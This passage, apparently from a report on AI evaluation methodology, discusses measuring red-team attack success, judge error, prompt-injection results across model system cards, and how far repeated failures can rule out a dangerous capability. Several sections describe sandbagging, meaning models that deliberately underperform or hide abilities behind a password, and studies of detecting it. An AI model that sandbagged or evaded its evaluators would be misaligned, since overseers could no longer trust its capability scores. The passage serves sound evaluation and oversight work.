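| 25 | 7 | 3 |
| 50 | 10 | 6 |
| 75 | 11 | 9 |
| 100 | 12 | 12 |

Another 25 hours on Y would probably turn up about three more weaknesses, whereas testers seem to have nearly stopped finding new ones in X. But the counts are small, and the curve for X may have flattened because the testers ran out of ideas rather than because few weaknesses remain. Bringing in a fresh team for the last few hours would help show which explanation is right.

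CART's closest equivalent is a plot of the cumulative failure rate against the number of tests. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the average over seven runs was 57.7% after 225 tests and 57.8% after 285. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the rate becomes stable in longer runs. But at a stable rate, the number of failures keeps growing, from about 130 per run after 225 tests to about 165 after 285. The rate also settled anywhere from 27.7% to 77.0%, depending on the Judge. To draw a discovery curve from these runs, someone would have to decide which failures were the same weakness in different words.

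### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers usually summarise red teaming with an attack success rate and use it to rank models or attack methods. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such rankings are justified only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and estimate them accurately.

One published comparison they examined fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one, but the new method had 392 chances to produce a harmful response to each request, while the established method had one. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. When they tested the new method themselves on two models, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all of the method's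 settings, so much of its apparent advantage came from the extra chances.

The requests can be flawed too. Another study reported success rates above 80% on two models for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule.

Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, can make equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

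TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. If TPR is 90% and FPR is 30% for one model, its reported rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% for the other, its reported rate is 46%. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge separately on each model. For rare successes, false positives can swamp the real ones. With a true rate of 2%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the reported rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes.

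To measure how much judges disagree, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, gave eight automated evaluators the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). A human annotator found little difference (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3). The first evaluator had missed many responses containing misinformation, and the second had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels are a useful reference point, but they came from one person and may contain errors.

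Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Wan and colleagues distinguish doing what the request asked from producing something that could cause harm. Confident instructions that wouldn't work meet the first standard but not the second, and they are poor evidence of a dangerous capability. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

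Some system cards make comparison easier by reporting success at several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model probably resists some attacks almost every time.

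Developers differ in how they report red-team effort. In a comparison from June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no evaluation of prompt injection for Gemini 3.x. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results at 1 and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. These two rates are comparable because the benchmark and the number of attempts were the same, but the 2.0% can't be fairly compared with Opus 4.5's 33.6%, even though both models come from Anthropic.

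### Whether to publish the hours

Publishing how many hours testers spent lets readers judge how serious a finding is. A weakness that a student finds in twenty minutes is a problem for anyone who releases the model, but most criminals may be unable to find one that took specialists 2,000 hours.

But hours are easy to inflate. A developer can count training and waiting time, hire many inexperienced testers, or leave a program running over a weekend. If 500 testers spend a total of 5,000 hours, they average only ten hours each, although a few specialists could have worked for weeks. Readers also can't tell much about testers' skill from hours. In the CART experiments, Kimi's average failure rate varied by a factor of 4.5 depending on the Challenger, and human testers may well differ as much. If readers treated a large total as a sign of quality, developers would have a reason to buy the cheapest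 hours available.

I think these objections are reasons to publish more detail rather than withhold the total. The range of hours per tester and a definition of what counts as an hour would make padding easier to spot. It would also help to know how long the same team took with an earlier model. If they needed 3 hours to succeed against the earlier model and 40 against the new one, the new model is probably harder to attack, since anything they had learned should have made the second search quicker. A team that wanted the new model to look safe could still work slowly on purpose, so the comparison is more convincing when the testers don't work for the developer.

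## Reporting a low score or a failure to find a capability

Testers can demonstrate a weakness they find, but if they search for 120 hours and find nothing, they can only describe where they looked. Evaluators have the same problem when a model fails every run at a task. In the invented test of hacking tasks, configurations A, B and C failed all 15 of their runs at the replica company network, and configuration D then took it over in one run out of five. If the evaluators had stopped before trying D, they could have truthfully reported that the model never took over the network.

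A score of 0 out of 15 can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the elicitation was too weak to bring it out, or that the model held back. Researchers call deliberately performing below one's ability "sandbagging". If a model sandbagged on the replica network task, every other low score it got is suspect too.

### Telling the explanations apart

Transcripts are the first thing to check when judging whether a low score reflects weak elicitation or a lack of ability. Refusals, cut-off instructions and runs that hit the token limit suggest weak elicitation. Repeated failures at the same difficult step under several prompts are more consistent with a lack of ability.

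Evaluators can also give the model increasing amounts of help. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes a test on the simulated network of a small online retailer, with 30 runs at each of three levels of help. Neither model solved it when given only the goal and a login key. With a rough plan of the attack, they made more progress but got stuck at the step where they had to run their own code on the web server. With part of the solution code, both succeeded fairly reliably, which shows that the network was solvable and that the models could operate the tools. Their failure with only the plan looks like a missing skill, but a better scaffold might have got them past that step, and a model that was holding back could have failed there on purpose.

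A model that succeeds with help may still lack the capability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating French words. OpenAI's solution code arguably supplies the capability too. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a working prompt may exist but be hard to find.

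### What a series of failures rules out

If a configuration succeeds with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, known as a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in 100 runs at that rate |
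|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The last column matters for an attacker who can keep trying. A 1% chance of success per run gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs. To bring the bound down to 1%, evaluators need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost $30,000 at $100 a run. In general, if evaluators see no successes, an attacker who makes the same number of runs could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

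All 30 of OpenAI's runs on the retailer's network failed, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the success rate per run. OpenAI's main measure for that test was pass@12, which would be 70% at that rate. The true rate may well have been zero, but 30 runs can't establish that.

Each bound applies only to the configuration and task that produced the failures. Configurations A, B and C each failed all five of their runs on the replica network, so the bound for each is 45%. Those 15 failures don't limit the success rate of configuration D.

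### Missing the strategy that works

Evaluators can get more runs by paying for them, but they have to think of each new elicitation strategy. Suppose one strategy in 20 would work, and the evaluators pick strategies at random from a large pool. If they try ten, there is a 60% chance that none will work (0.95^10). They would need to try about 45 strategies to cut that chance to 10%.

This assumes that a working strategy succeeds the first time it is tried. If it succeeds in only 30% of runs, evaluators who give each of ten strategies three runs will see no success 72% of the time. Using the same 30 runs on 30 different strategies would reduce that to 64%. An evaluator who wants to know whether any strategy works should therefore try many strategies a few times each, as long as new ones are quick to devise, and save repeated runs for those that succeed.

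Nobody knows what share of strategies would work in a real test. Skilled evaluators do better than random picking because they learn from transcripts, but their ideas tend to resemble one another. The calculation shows that ten failed prompts rule out little, but for these reasons it can't give the chance that a particular search missed something.

### Evidence that the search was good enough

Evaluators often report that the score stopped rising as they added tokens or effort. This is better evidence when the score levels off at 30% than when it stays at zero, because a score of zero stays flat until the first success. No model completed AISI's range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that ended at 20 million would have shown no completions even for the model that later succeeded. Counting completed steps helps, since a model that gets further with each increase in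 budget is still improving. Trying more strategies without progress is also weak evidence. If one strategy in 20 works, ten more attempts will all fail about 60% of the time.

Evaluators can test their set-up by running the same procedure on an older model of known ability. If that model solved 12 of these 20 tasks last year and solves only 4 now, something is probably wrong with the set-up. If it solves 12 again, the set-up works for the older model, but the new one may need a different set-up. The old score may also have been too low.

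A more demanding check is to hide an ability in a test model and see whether the evaluators can recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) still recovered most of the performance, provided the demonstrations weren't too poor.

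Passing this check shows only that a team can undo one kind of concealment. The team might still miss an ability that no human can demonstrate, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for such abilities. Fine-tuning also doesn't reveal what better tools or a better scaffold would add.

A second team can look for what the first one missed. Suppose one strategy in 20 works and each team tries ten at random. The chance of finding no working strategy falls from 60% with one team to 36% with two if the second team repeats none of the first team's strategies. It falls only to 46% if half are repeats, and stays at 60% if all are. People who have read the same papers will often have the same ideas, so the second team could write its list before seeing the first team's log, then check it against the log and replace any repeats. Even two teams working for a month will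 try fewer strategies than thousands of users will after release.

### When the model may be holding back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well evaluators can recognise deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless a trigger such as a password was present. The other three performed normally but had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators, such as overusing double negatives. A second team then spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly judging all three normal ones to be underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

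A statement such as "we looked for sandbagging and found none" therefore adds little support to a low score, especially if the evaluators looked only at outputs. According to OpenAI's system card, when METR tested o3, it noticed nothing in the outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but cautioned that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be detectable from outputs.

Training worked better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models. It sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This hardly matters for a decision about a threshold, because the developer should use the higher score whatever caused the increase. Training on tasks where the models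 weren't underperforming did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. Evaluators therefore need at least one correct solution to the kind of task they are testing, which they may not have for the most dangerous tasks.

These results come from ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators. The tests had clear right answers, and both underperforming models in the main experiment came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be harder to get full performance from a model that underperforms because of its own goals than from one trained to underperform. Such a model may also be easier to catch if it reasons about its strategy in words that evaluators can read.

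### How late a test may notice

Developers test a series of improving models, and a low score may mean that the tests are lagging behind. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of that lag. They put all dangers on a single scale, assume that tests never give false alarms, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. Each level u on the scale has a detection rate r(u), which is higher where testing is better. If a system's true level is y and the threshold is y\*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

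exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y.

If the detection rate were a constant 0.5 per unit of danger, tests would miss a system one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a system two units past it 37% of the time. At a constant rate of 2, they would miss these systems 14% and 2% of the time.

In Bova and colleagues' main illustration, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. With the better set of tests, evaluators notice the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. With a weaker set that has a quarter of the detection rate, they take 1.5 steps on average, and just under 10% of the time they never notice. Bova and colleagues then cut the detection rate sharply above level 6, as if nobody had written tests for the worst dangers. With the weaker set, the chance of never noticing rises to 40%. The average delay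 falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it leaves out the crossings that evaluators never notice.

The numbers are illustrative. A time step doesn't correspond to any number of months, and Bova and colleagues say that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it hard to work out the detection rates of real evaluations. Still, in their model a test that works only some of the time tends to reveal a danger well after it has crossed the threshold, so a clean result just above the threshold deserves little confidence. They also assume that test results persist, so rerunning the same tests on an unchanged system provides no new information.

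### Declaring a threshold not crossed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It also allows an internal committee to conclude that a model lacks a High or Critical capability if the model's scores on automated evaluations stay below levels set in advance. The committee may then recommend no further action. For o3, OpenAI called the results a lower bound and reported the committee's finding that the model had not reached the High threshold in any category. It added that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices the kind of help with biology that would cross that threshold.

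A lower bound below a threshold doesn't show that the true capability is below it. To conclude that it is, the developer also has to believe that better elicitation would not close the gap. OpenAI could justify that belief if it set the levels for its automated tests well below the point of real danger. It also tests versions of the model that rarely refuse, uses the best available scaffolds, and says it accounts for the remaining uncertainty. But OpenAI doesn't state in its framework how much it allows for that uncertainty.

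AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the point of these evaluations is to put an upper limit on capability. A developer can do that by adding a safety buffer to the score, based on a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would add. OpenAI mentions no such buffer, and its framework mentions a "conservative upper bound" only as a possible response to sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* similarly argued about the first version that no team of testers can elicit as much as internet users will after release, so developers have to allow for this when they set their thresholds.

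OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, but it had already paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. If it had waited for a final classification, that work would have continued under weaker security.

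"Cannot rule out" is a good reason for precautions when the results are already strong. It can't be the standard for every model. No test rules out a capability completely, so a developer who applied the standard literally would have to restrict even models that show no sign of danger. OpenAI has since begun revising its policy, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026.

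### A margin and a date for retesting

A developer can make a defensible decision without proving that a capability is absent, but it needs a margin large enough to cover the likely gains from better elicitation, and a date by which it will test again.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and a model solves 28 of 100 fresh tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound for that configuration is about 36%, which accounts for chance but not for better elicitation. Suppose users also raised the scores of the developer's last four models by 4, 8, 12 and 24 percentage points after release. Adding the average gain of 12 points to the bound gives 48%, just below the threshold, while adding the largest gain gives 60%, well above it. The developer therefore has to choose which gain to add before it sees the score.

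The largest gain is the safer choice, but the new model's gain could be larger. If the model is like the last four, the chance of that is one in five. A new technique can also add more than any margin based on past gains. For example, the Naptime scaffold added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score, which few developers would have allowed for.

That is why the result needs an expiry date. If better elicitation has been adding about two points a month, it would close the 14-point gap between 36% and 50% in seven months, so the developer should test again well before then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and notes that better scaffolding may require new precautions even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI commits to following advances in elicitation and reassessing its evaluations "as needed",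 but sets no date. Its framework also covers existing models when their conditions of use change significantly, such as when customers become able to fine-tune them.

AI Lab Watch would also prefer a buffer to rushed testing when a developer won't delay a release. The developer can then continue testing after release, although it needs a larger buffer if it has done less testing beforehand. Any retest should include new prompts, tools and scaffolds, because repeating the old set-up would mostly repeat the old failures.

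A report on a failed search might say, "Our best configuration failed the replica network task in all 50 runs, so its success rate could be as high as 5.8%. We tried 45 strategies, and a second team tried 20 others. We have not shown that the model lacks this capability. We will test again by 1 March, or within two weeks of anyone publishing a scaffold that raises scores on similar tasks by ten points." Readers can then check whether the developer retested on time.

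A retest is useful only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once a company has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies. Its safety margin therefore has to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as people use the model.

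## What to disclose, to whom, and how far current reports do it

When a developer says its model is safely below a threshold, customers, regulators and outside researchers have to decide whether to believe the claim, and most have only the model report to judge by. The complete record of an evaluation could run to thousands of transcripts, which few people would read and some could misuse. The developer therefore has to choose what to publish and what to show only to a trusted outsider.

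### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a checklist for deciding what to disclose. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it as a template for their reports, and outsiders can use it to grade them. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

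McCaslin and colleagues' 28 criteria fall into six groups, covering the threat the test is relevant to, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its further requirements. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns a full point on every criterion. They grade only what is in the report, so a human baseline published elsewhere doesn't count. Because they grade the reporting and not the test, a developer who runs a badly flawed evaluation can get full marks by describing it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

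These criteria bear most directly on adaptive choices:

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The versions tested, whether any was the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | If the released version went untested, an estimate of how its capability differs |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard testers tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't |
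| Elicitation | A brief description of prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold | Much more detail, including how evaluators designed the prompts, the token or time limits, and the sampling settings |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Alternative conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for each variation, or a reason for testing none |
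| Conclusions | The results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this in advance |

A report can earn half a point while giving much less than half of the information a reader needs. A developer can meet the minimum for elicitation without disclosing the token limit, even though the invented configuration C scored 21% or 38% depending on that limit. A developer can also meet the minimum for uncertainty without disclosing the number of runs.

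A developer can get full credit on the last criterion without having registered its interpretation in advance. It only has to state whether it did, and STREAM's template accepts either "was" or "was not". That is reasonable in a reporting standard, but it means a high grade is no evidence that anyone set the rules for interpreting results beforehand. The criterion also covers only how the developer interprets results, not how it searches for a configuration. A developer could register that a score of 60% would raise the model's risk level, then try any number of prompts and publish whichever score it preferred.

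STREAM's criterion on alternative conditions comes closest to covering the search through configurations. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routinely reporting variations will discourage cherry-picking. In their example, one model's mean score is 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, higher limits and the best of five answers. But a developer who had tried forty scaffolds could report only the same three conditions. STREAM's main text contains no request for the number of configurations evaluators tried and dropped.

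### Adaptive choices in STREAM's own examples

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate every criterion with invented text that they consider exemplary. The text on elicitation gives the token limit, the tools and the staff (six researchers for eight weeks, plus 120 hours of work by outside red-teamers), but a reader couldn't work out from it how often any single configuration succeeds.

The imaginary evaluators generate five answers to each question and keep the one that scores highest. When a question still gets a low score, they generate up to three more answers with different wording. The example doesn't define a low score or give the number of questions they retried.

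If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being right, the model would score 20% with one answer per question and 67% with the best of five. Three more answers to every failed question would raise the score to 83%. Choosing the best answer also requires a grader who can recognize a right answer, and a novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory has no such grader.

Two more sentences would have solved most of the problem: "We retried 18 of the 48 questions, and six then passed. This raised the score from 63% to 75%."

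According to the same passage, the evaluators developed their elicitation by trying it on a representative subset of the questions, reading the transcripts and adjusting the prompts and scaffold. McCaslin and colleagues don't make clear whether those questions also counted towards the final score. If they did, the evaluators tested the model partly on their development set.

The example for reporting performance also includes an adaptive choice. The mean score is 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and the best run scored 68.8%. That run used a prompt with a more academic tone, so it was a different configuration. If ten runs had all used the same prompt and their scores had followed a normal distribution, the best would have been at least that far above the mean only about 4% of the time. The new wording probably helped, so the evaluators should have reported it as a separate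 configuration and tested it again on new questions.

It is unclear which sources of variation the example's confidence interval, 42.1% to 52.5%, covers. It appears to reflect only the variation between ten runs of the same questions, because half its width, 5.2 points, equals twice the standard deviation divided by √10. If so, it is too narrow for a claim about other questions of the same kind. STREAM requires developers to give the confidence level but not to explain which sources of variation the interval covers.

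### Optional stopping and changes of plan

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) addresses evaluators' discretion more directly. Its authors reviewed 52 publications on evaluation practice, including STREAM, and condensed the 730 recommendations they extracted into a checklist. One item covers how evaluators handled multiple comparisons, optional stopping and flexible analysis choices, and which analyses they had planned. Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop, as a developer does when it ends the search while the score is still below a threshold. A full answer to that item would include the number of configurations tried. Other items cover held-out data and changes made during the evaluation.

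Ghosh and colleagues also built a public tool that gathers published results and shows which details are missing. They left out most questions about process, including those about commitments made before the test, pilot runs and changes during the test. Evaluators rarely publish this information, and earlier schemes that made people fill in new forms had not caught on. The tool instead has a field for a link to a preregistration, but that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. Someone who looks up a score there therefore can't learn how the evaluators arrived at the configuration.

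A preregistration can also provide less assurance than it seems to. McCaslin and colleagues let developers change a registered interpretation as long as they acknowledge the change. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that if researchers would have changed the plan had the data looked different, the plan doesn't control how often they reach false conclusions, even when they follow it exactly. Such changes are common. The paper cites estimates that 84% of 92 neuroscience articles and 87% of 31 exercise oncology trials departed from their preregistrations.

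In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the objection to making changes partway through applies mainly to the test tasks, the scoring rule and the number of test runs. It applies much less to new prompts and scaffolds tried during development, because evaluators then measure performance with them on held-out tasks.

Rubin points out that readers need a preregistration to detect optional stopping only when researchers haven't disclosed it. For a reader who trusts the writer, a sentence such as "We planned 20 runs and stopped after 12, when the attack first worked" is enough. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to leave that sentence out, so it is still useful for an outsider to hold a copy of the plan.

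### What developers reported in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the evaluations independently, all three researchers settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

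Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, and Reed and colleagues counted 23 in all. For 16 of these, at least one report met the minimum for at least one evaluation. For eight, at least one earned full credit. These totals flatter the industry, because they take the best result on each criterion from any of the reports. The individual evaluations did worse:

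| Model report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported evaluations | 5 of 19 |

No report earned any credit on the other seven criteria, which included the description of elicitation and the conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusions. Readers would have had little basis for judging whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak search for its capabilities.

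The choice of test format can hide progress between models. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct option. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct option, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Nobody concealed anything, since OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But readers of the original report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

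A missing baseline can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests. It plausibly matched them on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

All three graders had helped to write STREAM, and another group might have graded differently. The three reports predate the standard. They were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed, but Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 58 to 40 over its past two releases. That index covers much besides safety tests, so both trends could be real.

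Some publications from 2026 disclose individual adaptive choices. OpenAI explained that it had written new tasks after GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an existing set. AISI reported the run it had excluded from its Zero Energy results, and METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol based on different treatments of cheating. These disclosures concern tasks, runs and scoring, where the change is visible in the results. Readers cannot tell from the final score that a prompt was discarded, so they learn about it only if the evaluators mention it.

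### Missing settings in the wider literature

Records of other kinds of evaluation also omit basic details. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. The records for 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting, usually the limit on the model's output or the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty.

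In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the third parties disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none. Part of the collection comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so some of the missing settings may appear in the original publications, but readers would still have to find them there.

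When reports omit the evaluation settings, readers can't tell whether scores differ because one organisation used a better prompt, allowed more tokens or made a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold for flagging a disagreement.

Academic papers often omit even the date of the test. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of papers that test language models in applied fields, only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave it. The date matters because companies sometimes change a hosted model without changing its name.

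Researchers tend to report whatever is easiest to write down. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these papers, 96.9% named the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt, 15.1% reported on randomness in the model's answers, and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to cover such gaps, including the date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

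### The case for keeping details private

A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a good scaffold such as the one from the Naptime project, works as well for a criminal as for an evaluator. Rivals could copy elicitation methods that took a company months to develop. Published test questions can contaminate the next model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues also warn of "attention hazards", where announcing that a model is good at some kind of attack gives people the idea of trying it.

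Reed and colleagues suggest that concerns about attackers and commercial value might explain why the three reports contained so little about elicitation. These concerns justify withholding methods, but not withholding most of the numbers that readers need. Disclosing that evaluators tried 12 configurations on 20 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per run would not show anyone how to break into a network.

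A few numbers are more sensitive. A criminal who saw a low cost per success could decide that an attack is worth trying, and a list of success rates by technique would show which technique to copy. A developer could reasonably give those numbers to a government institute first and publish them after fixing the weakness.

Redaction can deal with part of the problem. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing at least one example question from every test, with the names of pathogens and the key steps removed but enough left to show how hard the question is. Reed and colleagues add that one published question is much less likely to contaminate training data than a whole benchmark.

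### How outsiders can check what stays private

For details that a developer can't publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation. The developer gives the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. Under STREAM, this counts as publishing the details. Reed and colleagues note that several companies already share a good deal with outside organisations, so attestation could build on that.

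A developer could divide the details like this:

| Detail | In the public report | For an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a configuration | Number tried, range of scores, stopping rule | Every prompt and scaffold, with dates and reasons |
| Test tasks | Number, difficulty, one redacted example | All the tasks, with evidence that evaluators kept them unseen |
| Runs | Numbers started, finished, excluded and repeated | Transcripts, including those of excluded runs |
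| Attacks on safeguards | Testers' hours, attempts and access | The attacks that worked |
| Plan | Date, and a list of later changes | The original, received before testing began |

The value of an attestation depends on what the reviewer did. "An independent institute reviewed our methods" could describe a month spent with the transcripts or an hour-long phone call. A useful statement would name the institute, list the records it saw and the facts it confirmed, and disclose who paid for the work. It would also list anything the institute requested but didn't receive.

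A reviewer who sees only the evaluators' log can't tell whether they left something out. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning against relying on a company's own evidence. One remedy is to compare the log with records that evaluators don't write by hand. If the log accounts for 300 million tokens and the company's computers processed 3 billion for the same project, someone ran tests that are missing from the log.

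Reviewers with access to the model and the frozen configuration can also test the result directly by running the model in that configuration on their own tasks. A similar score on those tasks is better evidence than any documentation, though it can't show how hard the developer searched. Outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, as Charnock and colleagues observed, so a developer that wants people to believe a rule-out claim has to offer more than a few days with the released product.

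An assessor who works inside the company during the evaluation can see more. They can watch the team change a prompt after a bad result or hear why it abandoned a scaffold, and the logs may not record either. But the assessor depends on the company, which controls what they see and may not invite a harsh critic back. Letting the assessor publish without the company's approval, except for agreed redactions, would help.

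### Different readers

Policymakers rarely have time to study sampling settings. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who build, run or use evaluations, and those who worked on policy wanted clear conclusions. Their tool therefore displays the same data in two ways. Researchers see a list of the missing settings, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A model report could put a short record beside each headline score and leave the full description for later pages. The record should appear wherever the score does, because journalists and officials will often copy the number from a summary.

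A company's leaders need to know about doubts that a score doesn't convey. STREAM requires developers to state how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret them. In the example from McCaslin and colleagues, three members of an eight-person team dissent, and outside experts review the dispute before the chief executive decides. Publishing such a disagreement is uncomfortable, but otherwise the public would see only the majority's conclusion.

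Regulators also read evaluation reports. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations as a key component of both the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and companies' own safety policies.

### A worked disclosure

The record below could replace the sentence "The model solved 35% of cyber tasks" in a draft model report. The developer, the model and all the numbers are invented. The last column marks the lines that readers need to interpret the 35%.

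| Line of the record | What a reader can infer | Essential? |
|---|---|---|
| We tested the release version of the model with its safeguards disabled. | The rate applies directly to someone who has stolen the model or got around its safeguards. An ordinary customer might get refusals. | Yes |
| We tried 12 configurations on 20 development tasks. They scored from 9% to 41%, and we froze the one that scored 41%. | The choice of configuration matters a great deal, so a less careful attacker might do much worse. The search was fairly small, so a better configuration may exist. | No |
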